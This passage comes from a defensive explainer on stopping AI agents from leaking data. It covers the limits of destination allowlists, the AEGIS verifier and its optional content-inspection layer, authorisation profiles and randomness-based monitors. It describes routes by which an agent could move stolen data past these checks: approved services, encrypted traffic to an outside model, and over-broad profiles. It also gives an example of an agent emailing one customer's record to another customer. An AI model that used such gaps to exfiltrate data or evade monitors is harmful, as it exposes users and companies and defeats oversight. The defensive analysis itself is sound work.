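Destination lists can't stop an agent from sending stolen data to an approved service. OpenAI notes that many legitimate websites forward visitors to other sites, so checking only the first domain is not enough. In its advice on Lockdown Mode, OpenAI also warns administrators not to let an agent write to a trusted app unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. A shared document on an approved service, for example, may have readers outside the company.

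AEGIS must always allow one such destination, because an agent that uses an outside language model has to keep sending it text. Li and colleagues describe this encrypted, approved traffic as a way for data to leave. Limiting the volume of traffic and the files the agent may read reduces the risk, but neither limit identifies a secret in a message of normal size.

Authorisation checks depend on the profile too. If the profile permits too much or omits a resource that matters, the verifier will accept a harmful action as compliant. Suppose a support agent is allowed to read customer records and email customers. If it emails one customer's record to another, the tool, the file and the type of recipient may all be permitted. A content rule that compares the name in the record with the recipient's name could catch the mistake.

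AEGIS itself has a content inspection layer, off by default, that searches tool outputs and messages between agents for known attack patterns, including Base64-encoded commands. Without that layer, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks in the controlled tests. Li and colleagues therefore present AEGIS as a complement to DLP.

Randomness tests are useful in fewer cases than other content rules. If a tool normally receives short messages in plain English, a long block of unreadable text is a good reason to hold the call, even if the destination is permitted. Metere's monitor similarly counts suspected hidden data against a separate budget for each destination. An alert about unreadable text would mean very little for a file-sharing service that receives encrypted archives every day, so the company would have to rely on who sent the file, who can open it and whether the task required it.
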